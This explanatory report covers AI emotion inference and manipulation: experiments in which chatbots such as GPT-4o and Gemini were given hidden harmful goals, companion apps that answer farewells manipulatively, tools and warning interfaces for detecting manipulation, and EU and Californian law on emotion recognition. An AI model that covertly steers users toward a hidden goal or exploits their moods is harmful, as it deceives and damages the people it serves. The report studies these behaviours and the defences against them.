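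Akbulut and colleagues suggest that such disagreements may partly reflect different definitions of personalisation. A model might mention someone's job, or it might choose an argument to suit their values. The setting could matter too, because a debater who knows an opponent's background may be able to anticipate their objections. Even a small effect could be harmful. If personalisation changed one person's mind in every 100, a company that used it on ten million people would change 100,000 minds.

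Shen and colleagues studied everyday advice instead of debates. They asked 1,035 people in the US and UK to discuss a question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim that was harmful to the user, such as promoting risky investments. In others, it had a beneficial hidden aim or none. Some versions of the model also received a profile of the participant. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, their ratings moved up or down by about 16 points.

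In the study, almost none of the existing tools for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations in which people changed their minds most. The best was a general rating of persuasiveness, whose correlation with the size of the change was only 0.14. How manipulative a conversation looks may therefore be a poor guide to whether it persuades people.

Language models were better at predicting how much a person's rating would change. Their predictions from the conversation and the person's starting rating had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes. Adding demographic details and personality scores made little difference. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.384 to 0.424. This suggests that such profiles help little in predicting how a particular conversation will affect someone, although a model might still use a profile to choose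 better arguments.

Manipulative tactics do not always make AI much more persuasive, either. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, US and India. On questions of public policy, 30% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 9% when it was given only a hidden goal. Yet people were no more likely to change their minds or sign a petition. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change, perhaps because people noticed them. On investments and food supplements, explicit instructions to manipulate did have a greater effect on some measures.

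An AI adviser with a hidden goal can strongly influence people's choices without special tactics. Jiang and colleagues cite experiments by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o secretly promoted an inferior option. The odds of people choosing it rose five- to eightfold, although they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would normally choose it, a fivefold rise in the odds would bring that to 56%. Shen and colleagues note that the hidden goal alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological strategies.

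None of these experiments tracked a person's emotions during a conversation and used them to choose what to say or when. The profiles that Shen and colleagues used described fairly stable traits, whereas a mood can change within minutes. Akbulut and colleagues list voice, video, companionship and highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people as subjects for future research. The most worrying possibility, a system that detects when someone's voice falters and makes its offer at that moment, is therefore largely untested.

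Researchers could test whether inferred emotions can be used to manipulate people by giving one group a chatbot that receives live estimates of their mood, and another group the same chatbot with estimates taken from other people. If the first chatbot changed more minds, the difference would come from using estimates of the person's own mood rather than from emotional language in general. Researchers would need to explain the experiment fully afterwards and use only harmless choices, which would limit what they could learn about important decisions.

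### Safeguards and the trouble with engagement

The simplest safeguard is for a chatbot to treat a goodbye as an instruction to stop. The companion app Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 farewells, which shows that this is possible. A shop could also let its chatbot use an estimate of the customer's mood to choose a tone or call a member of staff, but withhold that estimate from software that sets prices or recommends products.

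Businesses and regulators can test for targeting with the matched messages that Jiang and colleagues used. If an assistant recommends a refund to a calm customer and a voucher to an anxious one, the business should have to explain why. Outsiders who see only the conversation have a harder task. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that could tell exploitative sales talk from other sales talk with 79% accuracy, while general language models averaged at most 62%. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. They also struggled to tell whether a push came from the business or from the model itself when the business had told its assistant to hide the goal.

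Another option is to warn people during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that labels manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies, highlights the wording involved and explains what hidden goal the tactics might serve. They tested it on 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Those who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those who did not. Every participant was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether false warnings would make people reject good advice from an honest one. In an earlier trial of the design, people mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the chat, so warnings need to be short and close to the message.

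These safeguards depend on companies wanting to find manipulation, which can look like success in the metrics they usually track. If a companion app compared a neutral goodbye with a hint that it had more to say, the hint would lead users to send more messages and stay longer. Satisfaction scores may not expose the manipulation either, since people rated Sabour and colleagues' manipulative advisers as helpful, and the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study rewarded the chatbot for harming them.

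A company could instead ask users a week later whether they were glad they had stayed or taken the advice. It could also measure how long people remain in a conversation after saying they want to leave, and count that time as a fault. By that measure, the hint of something more to say would rank worst instead of best among the farewells De Freitas and colleagues tested.

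## Where is emotion inference used on people, and what does the law allow?

Software that analyses the parcel customer's voice can analyse the clerk's voice on the same call. A customer who dislikes this can shop elsewhere, but the clerk might have to quit. Lawmakers have treated customers and workers differently for that reason. Since February 2025 the EU has banned most systems that infer the emotions of workers and students from their faces, voices or movements, but it still allows such systems to be used on customers. California has passed a ban that protects only employees.

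### Hiring, call centres, shops and schools

Two companies dropped features that analysed people's faces, though no ban forced them to. HireVue, an American company that runs recorded job interviews, used to score candidates partly on their facial movements. It announced in January 2021 that it had stopped because the images added little to its analysis of candidates' answers. In June 2022, Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from its Face service, which had attributed more contempt to Black basketball players than to white ones. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are and doubts about whether inferences from faces hold across regions and groups.

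Other employers have kept using emotion inference, especially in call centres. *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes an example from the union federation that sponsored California's ban. The insurers MetLife and Humana used software from Cogito (now part of Verint) to check that call-centre staff sounded happy and receptive. Supervisors received reports showing which workers the software had prompted most often.

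The New York Times reported in 2019 that MetLife used the software with 1,500 staff and credited it with a 13% rise in customer satisfaction. That figure came from MetLife, and it does not separate the effect of judging emotion from that of simpler advice, such as a reminder to talk more slowly.

Shops and restaurants have also tried using AI to monitor how friendly their staff are. In 2024 the Japanese supermarket chain Aeon introduced software that scores employees' smiles and greetings. Burger King has begun testing a headset assistant in American restaurants that answers questions about recipes and stock, but also listens for phrases such as "please" and "thank you" so that managers can see how friendly the service is. Counting polite phrases is measurement rather than inference. Most of the legal restrictions start when a system infers emotion, for example by judging from a worker's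 voice whether they are really in a friendly mood.

Schools usually use emotion inference to find out which pupils are paying attention. In 2018 a school in Hangzhou, China, installed cameras that scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds and sorted their expressions into categories such as happy, angry and surprised. A pupil who looks blank may be bored or concentrating hard, so a school relying on these cameras could easily penalise pupils who are paying attention.

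Patents give some idea of what companies might build next. The Irish Times reported in August 2026 on patents for tracking moods at work. In a 2023 study, Karen Boyd and Nazanin Andalibi examined 86 patent applications for workplace emotion recognition and found that many of the proposed systems would trigger actions affecting people's jobs. Companies patent many things they never make, so the applications are evidence only of what they have considered.

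### What workers and employers say

Andalibi and colleagues also asked workers for their views in a survey of 395 American adults. About half raised concerns about privacy, about a third feared that employers would accept wrong inferences at face value, and roughly a third could see no benefit to themselves. Most were imagining the technology rather than describing their experience of it, so the survey shows people's expectations, not the technology's actual effects.

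The 15 workers interviewed for a smaller study by the same group regarded emotion inference as a deep invasion of privacy. The study suggested that workers might keep their real emotions private by performing the ones their employer wanted. If so, a call centre's software would record more cheerful voices even though the workers felt no more cheerful, as in Goffman's game of concealment.

Evidence from actual monitoring is stronger but less specific to emotion inference. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples, totalling more than 23,000 workers, to study electronic monitoring of all kinds. They found no evidence that it improved performance (a correlation of −0.01), and monitored workers reported slightly more stress (0.11). These averages cover many different tools, few of which inferred emotion, so a particular system could do better or worse. But employers can't assume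 that monitoring moods will raise performance.

Employers also argue that the tools can keep people safe. The business groups that opposed California's bill told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a blanket ban could cover tools that detect shouting or calls for help, unsafe driving, or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Local governments had the same worry about ordinary security cameras and ID badges. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the bill, replied that employers could meet these needs just as well in other ways.

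The employers' examples are reasonable, but most do not require emotion inference. A microphone can detect a shout from its loudness, and a vehicle can detect harsh braking without inferring whether the driver is angry. The cases are harder when the danger is the person's own state. One company sells mines a headband that estimates fatigue from brain activity and warns the wearer. A tired driver of a 200-tonne truck has good reason to want that warning, but may not want the readings stored for a manager. The company told customers they would own the data and could configure the reports.

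### Would a perfectly accurate system be harmless?

Better technology might fix the low accuracy described earlier, but Alexandra Prejan argues in a Leiden University thesis that these systems would do harm even if they were perfectly accurate.

The more accurately a system detects emotion, the less privacy people have. A shop clerk who is annoyed with a new manager can currently keep this private by being polite. If the shop had software that detected emotion perfectly, the clerk would have to stop being annoyed or accept that the manager knew.

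Accurate inferences can also help an employer act against its staff. The union federation told the Californian committee that Perceptyx, which analyses employee surveys, claimed it could build a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to unionise. The more accurate such an index was, the better a company could target its efforts to stop a union.

In HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of ‘emotional AI’ at work*, Emine Akar of the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, warns that machines may "begin to discipline us" by nudging people's expressions and behaviour. This can happen even if the software can't distinguish a cheerful voice from real happiness, because a clerk who knows that it gives cheerful voices higher scores will put one on.

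However, accuracy would remove some serious harms. A perfect system would not read neutral Black faces as angry, and in medicine or road safety a system's value depends on its accuracy. Prejan's conclusion therefore seems strongest where the person who receives the result has power over the person it describes. It is much weaker when a driver's own vehicle tells only them that they are too upset to drive well.

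The EU AI Act gives two reasons for its ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, the technology's weak scientific basis and the imbalance of power in those settings. More accurate systems would weaken the first reason, but the imbalance of power would remain a reason for the ban.

### What the EU bans

The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only emotions and intentions inferred from biometric data, which is data produced by technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics such as a person's face, voice or way of walking. Article 5 bans systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

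The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say it does, for consistency with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, and the Dutch data protection authority agrees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that intentions seem to fall outside the ban, since neither Article 5 nor the recital explaining it mentions them. Its example is software that predicts from an employee's face in meetings that he or she is about to resign. An employer would be taking a risk by relying on either reading, because the wording favours the narrower one and the Commission's guidelines, which favour the broader one, do not bind the courts.

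In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly. The term includes homes, cars and online meetings where people work, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A call centre may not track its staff's anger by webcam or voice. A company also may not analyse faces and voices on video calls to monitor a team's emotional tone, even to prevent conflict. The Commission makes an exception for coaching, so a worker may use emotion recognition for personal training if the personnel department never sees the results and they cannot affect the worker's job.

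The same approach applies to schools, universities and vocational training, so the cameras in Hangzhou would be illegal in the EU. Students may choose to use a language app that infers their emotions, but a school cannot require them to. An examiner may track students' eyes to check whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but not to detect anxiety.

The Act's exclusion of software that only detects a smile, like Canon's doors, leaves a gap. The Commission would let a broadcaster count how often its newsreaders smile, so an employer could presumably count a cashier's smiles and demand more of them. This would put much the same pressure on the cashier as software said to measure happiness. Renaming the result does not always avoid the Act's rules, though, because the Commission counts an "angry attitude" inferred from biometric data as an emotion.

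The medical and safety exceptions are both narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission limits the medical exception to certified medical devices and does not extend it to general monitoring of stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing fraud or theft. The employer must show an explicit need and may not reuse the data for other purposes. A system that detects a pilot's fatigue needs no exception, because fatigue does not count as an emotion.

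Text falls outside the ban because it is not biometric data. But typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, so the ban would cover software that inferred anger from how hard or fast someone typed. Whether it covers call transcripts is less clear, since the software has to process the voice to produce the words.

There is also some doubt about what "biometric data" means. EU data protection law uses the term only for data that can confirm who someone is, but the AI Act's definition leaves this condition out. The Commission relies on the AI Act's broader definition. However, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the term should also be interpreted under the Act in the light of data protection law. If the courts adopted the narrower meaning, the ban might not cover a camera that could analyse an employee's expression but not identify the employee.

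### What the EU allows on conditions

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal in the EU. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger, for example to help staff cope with difficult calls. A supermarket may use cameras to spot someone who seems about to commit a robbery, provided it tracks no employees and has sufficient safeguards. Excluding employees may be difficult, because a camera pointed at the tills will film the cashiers too. A shop that analyses a customer's call about a parcel may have the same difficulty, because it would have to keep the clerk's voice out of the analysis.

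These systems must meet two sets of conditions, which start on different dates. Since 2 August 2026, anyone using emotion recognition has had to tell the people exposed to it, at the latest when they first encounter it. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) two weeks before this duty began. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives as examples a wearable device that infers mood and a game that captures a player's expressions. The shop has to tell the parcel customer if its voice agent infers annoyance from their voice. This duty does not apply if its chatbot infers annoyance from typed words, though the customer must still be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.

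Emotion recognition is also on the Act's list of "high-risk" uses, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July to 2 December 2027. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that the amendments did not delay the duty to inform people.

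| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

Under the amended Act, a system in use before December 2027 must meet the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. A shop could therefore install an emotion detector in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting those duties. Public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A border lie detector like iBorderCtrl would be high-risk but not banned, because it judges travellers rather than workers.

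Companies must also follow data protection law, which restricted emotion inference before the AI Act existed. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank over software that analysed customer calls, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the authority wanted the bank to weigh employees' interests separately, because of their subordinate position. A European business that considers only the AI Act may therefore overestimate what the law allows.

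### When influence becomes illegal manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act contains two other bans that could apply to the hidden sales tactics described in the previous section. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Neither depends on biometric data, so both can apply to a text chatbot. The company does not have to intend the harm. It is enough that the system seriously distorts someone's behaviour.

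The rule applies only if the influence causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The airline customer whom the assistant steered away from a refund and towards a voucher was short of money, which could count as an economic vulnerability. The $270 difference may be a lot to that customer, but a court might not call the loss significant. Companion apps that keep people chatting for an extra minute after a goodbye would be even less likely to break the rule, unless the tactic contributed to something worse, such as dependence.

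The second ban does not cover moods well. A teenager is protected because of their age, whether or not they feel worthless when they see an advertisement. An adult who is anxious for one afternoon has no disability and may be in no special economic situation, so a regulator would have to use the ban on manipulative techniques against a company that timed its offer to that anxiety. The regulator would then have to prove that the technique changed the person's decision, which is difficult for a single conversation.

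### California's ban

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state. It also bars them from using these tools to collect neural data, which are measurements of nervous system activity.

California's definition of a surveillance tool is much broader than the EU's concept of emotion recognition. It includes any system that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour by means other than a person directly observing them. The definition doesn't require biometric data, so the ban can cover emails and chat messages. The ban applies to public employers, including the University of California, but not to work on aircraft or defence products where a federal law or contract makes the tool reasonably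 necessary.

In other respects California protects fewer people than the EU. Its law defines an employee as someone already employed, whereas the EU's ban also covers applicants. Under AB 1883, a company could probably still use a modern equivalent of HireVue's old software to judge the faces of Californian candidates, but not of its existing staff. The law doesn't protect students or customers either. An earlier version would have covered independent contractors, restricted facial recognition and banned inferences from the way people walk, but the legislature dropped these provisions.

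The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the law does not settle what counts as one violation. Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* (2026) points out that the total depends on how officials count. Suppose a company scores the emotions in 30 emails a day from each of 200 employees. The maximum penalty is $100,000 if each employee counts as one violation, but $3 million for a single day if each email does.

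The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that Senate amendments removed employees' right to sue, so they will probably have to rely on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce the law. The penalty can still go to the employee.

The law is least clear about safety. It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. If the final condition applies to every use, an employer may use cameras for safety only if they do not infer emotions, and the clause is redundant because it permits only what the law never banned. Barnes & Thornburg appears to read it this way. If the condition applies only to purposes other than safety, an employer may infer emotions whenever the aim is safety. HR Dive and HR Brew both describe the law as permitting safety tools, but do not discuss whether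 this includes tools that infer emotions.

The grammar slightly favours the second reading, since "or otherwise" seems to introduce a separate case, but the bill's history supports the first. In the April version, the safety clause applied only if the tool did not infer emotions. According to the committee's analysis, legislators had added the clause to make clear that the bill did not ban surveillance technology in general. A court could decide that the later wording clumsily summarises the April condition, or that legislators deliberately removed it.

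The EU limits its safety exception to protecting life and health, and requires the employer to show a need. California's clause, read as an exception, has neither limit. An employer could say that it monitored drivers' or cashiers' anger to prevent accidents and violence, and it would be hard to say what monitoring the exception didn't cover. An analysis of an earlier version for the California Legislature warned that a security camera able to detect a person's unease might lead to enforcement. If the clause is an exception, the employer could answer that a safety camera should detect unease.

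The law also contains no start date. New Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, and Barnes & Thornburg gives 1 January 2027 for this one. Until then, Californian employers can keep using tools the law will ban, unless another law prohibits them.

### Scoring the tone of an employee's emails

Suppose a shop buys software that reads its employees' emails and labels each email "calm", "frustrated" or "angry". Managers see a weekly score for every employee.

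Under the EU's AI Act, this software does not count as emotion recognition because it uses only the words in the emails, so neither the ban nor the specific duty to tell people about emotion recognition applies. But the Act lists systems for managing workers as high-risk, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission interprets this broadly enough in its draft guidance to include monitoring and evaluation. From December 2027, a newly installed system of this kind would therefore probably face the high-risk duties. Data protection law already applies, so the shop needs a lawful reason to process the emails this way.

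If the shop adds typing speed to improve the scores, the software starts using biometric data and the EU ban applies. The change could make a legal system illegal even if the scores became no more accurate or intrusive.

California's ban will cover the software from January 2027, whether or not it uses typing speed, because it collects employees' communications and uses AI to infer their emotions. The shop might argue that "angry" describes the email and not its writer, but this argument is weak if managers use the scores to judge people, because the label is useful to them only as information about the employee. A tool that only suggests replacing "as I already told you" with something more polite has a better defence, especially if only the writer sees the suggestion.

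The table compares this case with some others. It assumes that no special exemption applies.

| Use | EU AI Act | AB 1883, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the tone of employees' emails from the words | Not banned; probably high-risk | Banned |
| Inferring employees' anger from their typing rhythm | Banned | Banned |
| Inferring a job applicant's emotions from their face | Banned | Probably not covered |
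| Inferring a customer's annoyance from their voice | Allowed with disclosure; high-risk | Not covered |
| Using AI and a brain-activity headband to detect a driver's fatigue | Outside the emotion ban | Banned, unless safety is an exception |

The headband is the clearest test of California's safety clause because it is meant to prevent fatal accidents but collects neural data, which the law bans alongside emotion inference. If the clause is not an exception, California has banned an AI safety device that the EU's emotion ban does not cover.

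### Duties to notice distress

Some laws instead require companies to pay attention to users' feelings. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, including by referring them to crisis services. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm and publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue, unlike employees under AB 1883.

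Both laws exclude chatbots that only provide customer service, so the shop's chatbot would have no duty under them if a customer wrote that they wanted to die. The laws mainly address what users express, often explicitly. An operator can respond to "I want to kill myself" without estimating every user's mood. But someone as guarded as Sophie Rottenberg was with the people around her might never write such a sentence, and a protocol that relied on one would miss them.

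China has at least proposed going further. The draft of its rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025, required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. The rules have been in force since 15 July 2026, but only the final text is binding, so the draft doesn't prove that providers must now assess every user. To identify the few users in danger this way, a provider would have to continually make inferences about all the others, a drawback that the American laws largely avoid.

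A duty to notice distress can also conflict with a ban on inferring it. For example, a California employer might offer its staff a wellbeing chatbot that looks for signs of suicidal feelings in their messages. AB 1883 has no medical exception, and it defines surveillance tools broadly enough to include a system that collects employees' communications. The chatbot's legality could therefore depend on whether the safety clause is an exception at all, and on whether preventing a suicide counts as ensuring safety.
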